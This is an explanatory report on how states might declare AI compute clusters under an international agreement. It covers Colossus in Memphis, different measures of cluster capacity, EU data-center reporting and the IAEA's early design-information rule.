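# Declaring AI clusters under construction, expansion and reconfiguration

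## How an AI cluster is built and why the date of declaration matters

An AI cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work together on one computing job. Companies use large clusters to train AI models and to run them for customers, and the size of a cluster limits how large a model its owner can train in a reasonable time. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI therefore start with the hardware. Each state would submit a *declaration* to an international body, formally stating that a facility exists or is planned and giving the required details, and inspectors would check it. The event or figure that makes a declaration due is its *trigger*. The trigger could be the decision to build, the arrival of the chips, the first computing job or a measurement above some threshold, and on a large project these can be months or years apart.

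### From chip to site

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and their computing capacity is usually measured against one model, NVIDIA's H100. An *H100-equivalent* is 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the peak rating of one H100. Counting chips alone would mislead, because newer chips can perform more operations a second. In the figures for the Memphis site described below, one B200, a later NVIDIA chip, counts as about two and a half H100s.

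A server holds several chips, commonly eight for the H100, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. NVIDIA's rack for its newer chips holds 72 GPUs, is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Cables and switches join the racks into a network, and without it they would be separate computers. A data hall is a room of racks, and a site is the land with its halls, cooling plant and electrical substation. A site may hold more than one cluster, and a cluster may also extend across several sites.

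### The usual order of work

A developer first secures land and electricity. Power mostly determines the location, since few places can supply hundreds of megawatts to one customer. The developer then gets permits, typically for building, water and air quality. The air permit is needed because backup diesel generators pollute. Builders then clear the ground and put up the shell and roof, while other crews install the substation and cooling equipment. Once this work is done, technicians install the racks and connect the network.

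Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, during which the interior, racks and network are installed. This period ends with *commissioning*, when the builders test the system to show that it works and the owner accepts it. The first jobs follow, often while crews are still working on the next hall. Among the large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, some of it projected. The owner later replaces old chips with newer ones and eventually removes those too.

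In practice, developers do not always follow this sequence. They may bring in temporary generators when the grid connection is late, or take over an old factory instead of building a new shell. Companies also disagree on when a site is "operational". Some give the date it first draws power for operation, and others give the date the computing clusters come online. If a treaty used the word without defining it, its parties could disagree in the same way.

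### Colossus in Memphis, 2024 to 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) set up Colossus, an unusually well-documented cluster, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The table is based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a running estimate from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. IT power is the electricity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | What happened |
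|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | none | Work starts with a new road on the site |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | Part of the first phase |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | First phase complete |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | xAI adds 30,000 B200s |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Some chillers gone, cooling towers going up |
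| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Third substation due in service |
| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | No major change on site since February |

xAI advertises that it built the first phase in 122 days. Musk gave the number on 2 September 2024, in a post that Fortune (2024) reprinted: the team had brought 100,000 H100s online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". The investment firm BOND dates the first job across four data halls to 30 August, and 122 days before that is 30 April. Epoch AI's dates give 131 days from the new road to the first 100,000 chips. But Semafor reported, from unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that all 100,000 chips ran at the same time only in late September, which stretches the count to about five months. The claim is roughly right, then, if the clock stops at the first large job, and too short if it stops when the whole cluster worked at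 once.

Musk had already announced on 22 July that Colossus was live. Data Center Dynamics contrasted this with an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that around 32,000 GPUs were on site, and noted that the grid was supplying only 8 MW. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 GPUs. Colossus therefore has at least four possible "switched on" dates, from 22 July to late September, and an operator could defend any of them.

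The speed at which Colossus was built is a poor guide to other projects. xAI had been told to expect 24 months, according to its *Our gigafactory of compute*, but it started with an existing building that had a large water main and a gas main beside it. A rule requiring declaration when construction of a new building starts would have missed Colossus. The last steps were the fastest, with training starting 19 days after the first rack was on the floor, according to NVIDIA (2024). That figure comes from the supplier's press release, which gives no calendar dates, and it may not refer to the full 100,000 chips. Even so, if declarations were due when racks arrive, inspectors could have less than three weeks before the cluster is in use.

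xAI's Colossus cluster began running jobs before the grid power it needed had been approved. Slides in *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), from the Memphis utility MLGW, show 8 MW available at once, 50 MW by 1 August and a 150 MW substation in 2025. LPM (2024), a Kentucky public broadcaster, reported that the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power supplier, approved xAI's larger request only in November 2024. By then Colossus had been running jobs for two months, with gas turbines making up the shortfall. The grid connection reached 150 MW in 2025, and MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) records a second request for the same amount, still awaiting approval. A declaration tied to approval of the power contract would have arrived after training had begun, even though that approval sounds like an early step.

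The public record also lagged when the project began. Local officials and business leaders announced the project in June 2024, some weeks after work had started. Several city council members told NPR (2024) that they had learned of it the night before the announcement or on the same day. At the press conference, the head of the chamber of commerce declined to give the location, citing "global security concerns".

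Expansion began almost at once. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, while Epoch AI puts that many chips online in February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. xAI may be counting chips in the building and Epoch AI chips in service, which is one reason why planned, installed, powered and measured capacity need separate names. The dip in September 2025 probably has a similar cause. Epoch AI noted that chillers had left the site, not chips, so the dip most likely reflects a fall in the capacity that the cooling could support. The site's user changed in May 2026 without major physical alterations, when the AI company Anthropic signed an agreement for all of the site's computing capacity, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs.

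### What outsiders can see

Satellite images show the early, heavy work well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, free low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and new buildings, and sharper commercial images show substations, rows of generators and the fans on each cooling unit. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the plant can remove, then estimates the IT power from that heat and the likely number of chips from the IT power. About 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Permits also give the number of generators and often the planned number of buildings.

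Installing racks and cabling, commissioning the cluster and running the first job all happen indoors. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips, and they infer these steps from a finished building with cooling and power in place, sometimes helped by thermal images from drones. For example, the project at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, began in March 2025, and by 22 August SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers in pictures of the site. They provide about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips of NVIDIA's GB200 generation. The same pictures showed no substation or turbines on the site. xAI had put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which in August 2026 estimated the site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW.

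Most of the steps that outsiders can date come before a cluster can compute anything. An international body would depend on the declaration itself, or on inspectors, to date the steps that make it a working cluster.

### A detailed draft, and no agreement in force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted what is probably the most detailed treaty text on AI so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until developers could continue safely. States would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these rules, they would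 place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection.

A covered cluster is any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are housed together, are connected by fast links or share workloads. That threshold corresponds to about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. A single 72-GPU rack exceeds it, as do three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

The cutoff of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak rate perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days, so someone with an undeclared set could do modest work, but reaching the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> would take two years. Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and they doubted that states could find much smaller clusters. They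 judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They acknowledge that the cutoff might have to drop to 8.

Colossus, at 276,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 17,000 times over this low threshold, and passed it with the seventeenth H100. On a large site, "when capacity exceeds the threshold" therefore means, in effect, the day the first racks arrive, which doesn't show how much more capacity is coming. A low threshold determines which clusters a state must declare, but not when it should report the rest of a large one.

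Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 therefore describes a staged path. The United States and China would begin by making joint commitments and tracking chips domestically. They would then open secure channels between officials, disclose information about the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later.

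As of early October 2026, no international agreement in force requires a state to declare an AI cluster. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China had just agreed to hold talks, with a meeting due by November. Both official statements, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted terms contain no duty to report hardware. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying incidents at most, not comprehensive governance, and one thought the summit's limited results might already be close to what the relationship could bear. The incident channel would belong to the second stage of MIRI's scheme,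 but that stage also includes disclosure of hardware.

### Too early or too late

Requiring declaration early, such as at the decision to build, gives inspectors time to learn the layout before the equipment is running, but it also puts projects on the register that later shrink, stall or move. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. In July 2024 Elon Musk was planning to add 300,000 B200 chips the following summer, but the original Memphis site received 30,000 and the larger expansion went to Colossus 2. A state that had declared 300,000 in good faith would have had to correct the figure to 30,000.

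A late trigger, such as a measurement of the running cluster, produces more accurate numbers, but by then the cluster is already in use. Delay matters more when sites grow quickly, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It estimates that Colossus went from 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in 22 days. If a rule had waited for proof that all the chips could run together, the declaration would have been due about four weeks after the first job across the four halls.

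## Choosing which capacity figure to declare

A drafter who sets a threshold of 15,000 H100-equivalents must also specify which capacity counts towards it. It could be the capacity the developer plans to build, the capacity of the chips installed so far, the capacity the power supply can support, or the performance measured in a test of the finished cluster. The power supply may be too small to run all the installed chips, and measured performance is almost always lower than the sum of the chips' ratings. On a single day, one of these figures can be several times another, and each can cross the threshold in a different month.

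### Four figures and their formulas

Dividing operations per second by 990 trillion gives a capacity in H100-equivalents, so all four figures can use the same unit.

*Planned capacity* is what the design or the permits allow the finished site to hold:

planned capacity = sum over all halls of (chips planned × peak rating per chip) ÷ 990 trillion

The evidence consists of drawings, permits, board decisions, power contracts and chip orders. Few of these documents mention chips, so an inspector has to work out the number of chips from buildings, generators or megawatts. A developer can understate the figure by declaring only the hall under construction, or by assuming an older chip than the one it plans to buy. The declaration should therefore name the chip model used to calculate the figure.

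*Installed capacity* counts the chips physically in place, powered or not:

installed capacity = sum over all chip types of (chips in place × peak rating per chip) ÷ 990 trillion

Inspectors can check the capacity in place against delivery records and serial numbers, and by counting racks. An operator can understate it by keeping chips in a nearby warehouse, listing them as spares, or quoting a rating that understates their speed. A rule should also define whether chips still in their crates count as "in place".

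*Powered capacity* is the part of installed capacity that the available electricity and cooling can run at once. For a hall with one type of chip:

powered capacity = the smaller of installed capacity and (available power ÷ power per chip) × (peak rating per chip ÷ 990 trillion)

"Available power" here means the electricity that can reach the computing equipment or the heat that the cooling can remove, whichever is lower. Substation ratings, utility contracts, cooling equipment and meters all provide evidence of it. Listing only the grid connection understates the figure when a site also generates its own power, as Colossus did with gas turbines. Power can also arrive years later than planned. According to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion data center at Loughton in England in October 2026, reportedly after the local network operator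 warned that adequate power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

*Measured capacity* is the highest performance shown by an agreed test or recorded in operation:

measured capacity = highest operations per second achieved ÷ 990 trillion

Test logs and operating records support this figure, and the logs ideally come from a test that inspectors watched during commissioning. This figure is the easiest of the four to lower artificially because, without changing the hardware, an operator can test only part of the cluster, tune the software badly or delay the test.

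### A model site

This example uses an invented site. Its developer plans four halls of 20,000 H100s each, and each hall needs 28 MW at 1.4 kW a chip. The full site would have 80,000 H100s, about half the average for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives Epoch AI's November 2026 total as 15.8 million H100-equivalents across 96 sites.

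Technicians fill Hall 1 in month 16, when only 14 MW is available. Full power arrives in month 20, and Hall 1 then reaches 70% of its theoretical peak in a test. Hall 2 comes into full use in month 23 and performs equally well. For simplicity, the table assumes that each hall fills all at once.

| Month | Event | Planned | Installed | Powered | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer approves four halls | **80,000** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
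| 16 | Hall 1 full, 14 MW available | 80,000 | **20,000** | 10,000 | no test |
| 20 | Hall 1 at full power | 80,000 | 20,000 | **20,000** | 14,000 |
| 23 | Hall 2 in full use | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | **28,000** |

The bold figures are the first in each column to exceed 15,000. Planned capacity crosses this threshold in month 0, installed capacity in month 16, powered capacity in month 20 and measured capacity in month 23.

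A rule based on measured capacity would leave Hall 1 below the capacity threshold for the three months between the last two dates. At its tested rate of about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, the hall would take only 20 hours to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs.

The measured date also depends heavily on the test results. Hall 1 exceeds 15,000 only above 75% of its peak, so a result of 76% instead of 70% would bring the crossing forward from month 23 to month 20. If both halls reached only 35%, they would total 14,000 and the site would stay below the threshold until Hall 3 opened.

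### The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), needed a definition of capacity for plants that might never run at full output. Article II, paragraph 10, defines production capacity as the quantity of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year, based on the process actually in use or, if the process is not yet operational, the one planned.

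Under the Convention, the preferred figure is the *nameplate capacity*, the output under conditions optimised for maximum quantity, "as demonstrated by one or more test-runs". If that figure is not available, the *design capacity*, a theoretical calculation of the same output, replaces it.

This number has legal consequences. States must declare and destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, but a facility that can synthesise less than 1 tonne of the relevant chemicals does not count as one. The exception depends on what a plant could produce, so a plant able to make 2 tonnes would not qualify by making only 200 kilograms.

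Several parts of the definition would suit an AI agreement. It assigns a plant a capacity before the plant opens, so the owner cannot avoid declaring one by delaying the first test. It requires optimised conditions, which rules out a deliberately slow test, at least on paper. It also defines capacity for a specific chemical, and an AI rule would have to name the type of calculation.

However, if a drafter copied this order of preference for the model site, Hall 1 would drop below the threshold just as it reached full power. Its calculated capacity would be 20,000 H100-equivalents until month 20, when the test would replace that figure with 14,000. The gap between calculated and tested capacity is probably wider for computers than for most chemical plants, since a chip's peak rating assumes its arithmetic units are always busy. An AI agreement could avoid the drop by using the higher of the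 two figures.

### Theoretical peak and benchmark results

Supercomputer owners have long reported both kinds of figure. The TOP500 (2026) ranking lists a theoretical peak (Rpeak) and a benchmark result (Rmax) for each machine. The benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The table gives figures in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) for seven of the top ten machines from June 2026, with percentages calculated from the list.

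| Machine | Main processor | Theoretical peak | Benchmark | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% |
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% |
| Aurora, US | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | 1,226 | 1,000 | 82% |
| Eagle, US | NVIDIA H100 | 847 | 561 | 66% |
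| HPC6, Italy | AMD MI250X | 607 | 478 | 79% |

Choosing theoretical peak or benchmark performance can reverse a ranking. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine, but LineShine leads the list on the benchmark. Aurora's peak is 61% above JUPITER's, while their benchmark results are almost equal. Aurora and Frontier would exceed a threshold of 1,500 petaflops by peak but fall below it by benchmark.

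No fixed percentage converts peak performance into benchmark performance. Frontier reaches 66% of its peak and HPC6 reaches 79%, although both use the same AMD accelerator and belong to the same family of HPE machines. The model site's 70% is at least realistic. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, scored 220.79 petaflops, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That is 70% of its 64-bit rating of 317 petaflops.

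Even the theoretical peak depends on which clock rate is assumed. TOP500 uses the processor's advertised rate and warns that some processors can run faster in "turbo" mode. A treaty would also have to specify which clock rate to use, or simply attach a table of agreed ratings for each chip model.

A drafter who prefers measured capacity must also choose the test, because results for the same machine can differ by a factor of 360. In one edition of the list, LineShine reached 2,198 petaflops on HPL and 7,920 on HPL-MxP, a version of HPL that allows lower-precision arithmetic. It reached 22 on HPCG, which depends more heavily on moving data through memory.

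Owners of AI clusters have little established practice to follow. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to new hardware going into AI data centers instead of traditional supercomputers. An inspector who suspects that a cluster's score is too low therefore has few published results from similar clusters to compare it with.

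### How number formats change the count

Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI work can use 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can perform more operations per second on them.

Lux shows how large the effect can be. It has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists its peak as 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20,000 petaflops in 8-bit and 40,000 petaflops in 4-bit.

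One correction is to multiply the speed by the length of the numbers. The definitions in *Article II* of a draft AI treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use this method, called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula includes a factor of two. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. The formula excludes "sparse" ratings, the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in a fixed pattern. The results below assume that Lux's published ratings exclude them too.

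| Rating used for Lux | H100-equivalents, raw operations | H100-equivalents, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, 317 petaflops | 320 | 1,280 |
| 8-bit, 20 exaflops | 20,200 | 10,100 |
| 4-bit, 40 exaflops | 40,400 | 10,100 |

TPP is the same for the two short formats and puts Lux below a threshold of 15,000, whereas a raw count in either format puts it above. But the 64-bit rating gives a far lower TPP of 1,280, and an operator could cite the formula to justify declaring it, because the draft does not specify which format's TPP counts. The draft should say that the highest TPP across all supported formats applies.

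The same draft measures training runs differently. It takes the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. A training run using all of Lux's 4-bit capacity would accumulate operations at 40 exaflops, four times the rate inferred from the machine's TPP. Both methods can be defended, since one measures hardware and the other measures work, but a cluster's declared capacity should be converted before it is used to estimate the cluster's possible training total.

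### Utilisation and power caps

*Utilisation* is the share of peak performance that a cluster achieves on a real job. It depends on the model, the software, the network and how often parts fail, so it may vary between jobs on the same cluster. An operator can honestly report a low figure even if a better team could get far more from the same chips.

Inspectors cannot yet settle such a dispute reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists as an open problem how to estimate the best utilisation a given cluster can achieve on a given job, and the power it should draw at that level. It suggests power meters as a possible way to check whether declared jobs account for all the computing done. Operators could fit these meters to existing clusters, but the method still has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate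 trusted computers for the analysis.

A different problem arises when an operator caps each chip below its full power. The chip slows down, but the loss of speed is usually smaller than the saving in power, because the highest clock rates also require higher voltages.

In month 16 the model site has 20,000 chips but only 14 MW of power. The formula for powered capacity uses 1.4 kW per chip, which gives 10,000 chips. If the equipment allowed it, the operator could instead run all 20,000 at 0.7 kW each. If the chips kept 60% of their speed, an invented figure, the hall would deliver the equivalent of 12,000 H100s at their peak rating. If they kept more than 75%, it would exceed 15,000 H100 equivalents four months before the date in the table.

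All 20,000 capped chips are running "at once", so a strict reading of the definition gives a powered capacity of 20,000, even though the caps reduce their combined speed. A rule that uses this figure should specify the power per chip and whether caps lower the declared capacity. Letting caps lower it would be risky, since an operator can usually lift a cap by changing a setting.

### Why a threshold in megawatts drifts

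A fixed limit in megawatts gradually allows more computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. Electricity is therefore an imperfect substitute for counting chips, even though utilities meter it and outsiders can estimate it.

Machines already in service can draw very different amounts of power for nearly the same measured capacity. In TOP500's figures, Aurora draws 38.7 MW for 1,012 petaflops on HPL, while JUPITER draws 15.8 MW for 1,000. A limit of 20 MW would cover Aurora but not JUPITER.

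The model site's 15,000 H100s, at 1.4 kW each, come to 21 MW, and a drafter might write that figure into the agreement as an equivalent threshold. The two would stop being equivalent once newer chips needed less power for the same computing capacity. When xAI added 30,000 B200 chips to Colossus, Epoch AI's estimate for the site rose by 76,000 H100-equivalents and 62 MW, or about 0.82 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 21 MW supports roughly 25,700 H100-equivalents, about 70% more than the drafter intended.

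Planned capacity has the same weakness when it is based on a power contract. A 28 MW hall that holds 20,000 H100s could instead hold B200s equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. Four such halls would then reach roughly 137,000 H100-equivalents instead of 80,000, without the developer adding a building or asking for more electricity.

Megawatts are still useful for deciding which sites to check. An agency could ask questions about any site above a certain power level and then apply the legal threshold to the chips. It would need to lower that power level as chips improved. Many of the sites above it would have no AI cluster, because a power figure also includes ordinary servers and storage.

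### What the European Union counts

The European Union already requires large data centers to report information about themselves, mainly on power and energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers with an *installed information technology power demand* of at least 500 kW. This is the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. At 1.4 kW per chip, 500 kW corresponds to about 360 H100s.

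If an operator cannot determine that sum, it may report the *rated information technology load*, the maximum load that the site's power distribution and cooling can support at the desired level of service. The two measures resemble installed and powered capacity, expressed in kilowatts. For Hall 1 in month 16, the nominal demand is 28 MW. The rated load could be 14 MW if the site's own equipment limits the load, or 28 MW if the site is ready and only the grid supply is missing. The operator must say which measure it used, and an AI agreement could sensibly copy this requirement.

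When the installed demand changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, which would also suit an AI agreement badly. A site that had 28 MW of equipment from January and added another 28 MW on 1 October would report 35 MW, although it ended the year with 56 MW. An average makes sense for a rule about yearly energy efficiency, but a rule about thresholds should use the highest value reached.

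The Regulation requires operators to report computing capacity as of 31 December each year. The figure is based on ratings from SERT, a test of server performance and energy use, which operators may take from the manufacturer or from a table arranged by the part number of the central processor (CPU). These ratings are probably a poor measure of a cluster in which GPUs do the work. Operators also measure the year's energy consumption, but none of the required indicators gives the number or speed of AI chips. The Commission and the member states keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the public sees only totals and averages.

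The Regulation is clearer about when a data center is operational. It requires operators to report the month in which the site "started providing information technology services". A long test before the site first serves users might not count under that definition, so an AI agreement would have to mention test runs explicitly.

In September 2026 the Commission adopted an amendment that would allow planned figures. Operators of unfinished sites could voluntarily report the performance they expect after two calendar years of operation, and would report actual data from the first year of operation, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), has these operators enter "DESIGN" instead of a starting date to distinguish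 forecasts from measurements. The amendment would also move the measurement of computing energy closer to the equipment, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object.

InfoCom also reports that data centers are exempt if they exclusively serve a member state's defence and civil protection. An arms control agreement could hardly keep that exemption, so the European database would be incomplete for such an agreement even if it counted chips.

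### Which figure should decide

Planned capacity is the only figure available early enough to warn inspectors. Installed capacity is the best test of whether a cluster has crossed the threshold, because inspectors can count chips without judging the operator's software, and the count doesn't fall when the power fails or a test goes badly. The declaration should also include powered and measured capacity, which show how much of the hardware is usable and how well it works.

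An operator could fairly object that installed capacity overstates what a site can do. In month 16, Hall 1 would count as 20,000 H100-equivalents even though it would have enough electricity to run only half its chips at full power. This matters little if the agreement only requires reporting, because the operator can explain the power shortage in the same form. The objection is stronger if the agreement also limits how much computing a state may use, because a limit based on installed chips would count capacity the state cannot yet run.

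The draft AI treaty also relies on installed chips. It sets the threshold by "aggregate effective computing capacity", which it defines as the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings. An operator with a poor test result might claim that "effective" means what the cluster achieves in practice. Deleting the word would remove the ambiguity without changing the calculation.

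## Declaring at the decision to build: the nuclear rule

Since 1992, a rule in nuclear *safeguards* has required states to declare new facilities before construction starts. Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirms that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and each does so through a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. Iran agreed to the 1992 rule in 2003 and has since stopped applying it twice, so its record shows how useful a requirement for early notice is when a state disputes that it has to comply.

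### The duty to provide design information

Inspectors need to know a plant's purpose and layout before they can monitor it, so the agreements require the state to provide *design information*. Under the model text reprinted in the IAEA's guidance for states (2016), this must include the facility's purpose, nominal capacity and location, the arrangement of its important equipment, the flow of nuclear material through it, and the procedures for accounting for that material. States submit this information on a standard form, the design information questionnaire.

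Paragraph 42 of the model agreement requires the state to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The exact time limit, which paragraph 42 leaves to the *Subsidiary Arrangements*, is in Code 3.1 of that document. The *Subsidiary Arrangements* contain working details that the IAEA and the state can change by mutual consent without amending the agreement.

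This division allowed the IAEA to seek an earlier deadline in 1992 without renegotiating the agreements. It also meant that a state could miss the deadline and still have grounds to argue that it had honoured the agreement.

The model arrangements treat any facility already under construction when the agreement takes effect as an existing one, so the state describes it at the outset along with its finished plants. An AI agreement would need a similar provision, because many clusters would be partly built when it took effect.

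### From the arrival of material to the decision to build

Under the old Code 3.1, a state normally had to submit the completed questionnaire at least 180 days before the facility was to first receive nuclear material. The state chose the date of that first delivery, so it could postpone its declaration by postponing the delivery. Inspectors who had never heard of the plant could not tell when the deadline had passed.

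The weakness of this rule became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when IAEA inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme. Some of its plants, including Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya, were already using nuclear material, so Iraq had broken the existing rule by hiding them. Three others, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, were at an advanced stage of construction but had received no nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm duty to report them yet.

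The late deadline also caused trouble with states that intended to declare. When inspectors received the design a few months before the first delivery, construction had often gone too far for them to check details visible only at an earlier stage.

In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report a facility as soon as they decided to build it. Britain, France, Russia and the United States supported the idea on the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that sets IAEA policy. But Germany, supported by Canada, Cuba and Egypt, argued that it would be hard to say so early in a project which information mattered. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign firms sometimes help to design a plant and would have to agree to the disclosure. India and Zaire thought the earliest information too trivial and too expensive to collect. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states provide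 the information in stages, and the version the Board approved in February 1992 took that approach.

Similar objections would probably come up in an AI negotiation. A developer that has just approved a site may not have chosen its chips, and a foreign supplier or customer may have to consent before the state can disclose a contract.

| | Old Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | No separate notice | As soon as the state decides to construct or to authorise construction, whichever is earlier |
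| Completed questionnaire | Normally at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Further information | No fixed stages | During project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning |

The first notice under *Modified Code 3.1* can be very short. The IAEA's guidance gives the example "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each". The state can provide the physical location, drawings and process layouts later, as it settles them.

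Both versions of the code set a limit of 180 days, counted back from the arrival of nuclear material in the old code and from the start of construction in the modified one. These dates can be years apart for a reactor but are much closer for a fast AI project, where even the old limit could be hard to meet. For Colossus, the old limit, counted back from the first job across its four halls on 30 August 2024, would have fallen on 3 March, more than seven weeks before work started on the site. The modified limit would have fallen in October 2023, when a company moving that fast may not yet have chosen a site.

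The Board's decision called on states to provide the information and asked them to adapt their Subsidiary Arrangements with the IAEA, but it did not itself change any state's arrangements. Iran adapted its arrangements eleven years later, in a letter of 26 February 2003. Coverage was still incomplete in 2009, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009). More than 60 states with little or no nuclear material had older agreements without a comparable duty, and 27 NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force.

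### Iran's return to the old deadline

On 29 March 2007 Iran informed the IAEA that it would go back to the old version of Code 3.1. The IAEA replied that neither side can amend or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements alone. The IAEA relies on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows changes only if both parties agree. Iran has maintained that only the old deadline applies to it.

The IAEA's Legal Adviser examined the dispute for the Board in March 2009 and found that Iran could not suspend the modified code by itself, so its failure to provide early design information was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the Legal Adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old timing was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 is broadly phrased, and for some 22 years before 1992 the IAEA had accepted the old code,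 which required notice 180 days before the first delivery, as satisfying the requirement to give notice "as early as possible". It is hard to argue that by 2007 the same wording required notice several years earlier.

A reasonable reply is that the model text of Article 42 also requires the parties to set time limits in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran had agreed to one there, so ignoring it could count as ignoring a requirement of the agreement itself. The Legal Adviser's statement did not take the argument that far.

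Even a clear breach would have had no automatic consequence. The Legal Adviser explained that "non-compliance" has no special definition in the IAEA's Statute and does not oblige the Board to act. The Board has to judge whether the IAEA can still verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, and it may then report the matter to the Security Council.

The Board did find Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but on other grounds. Its resolution cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

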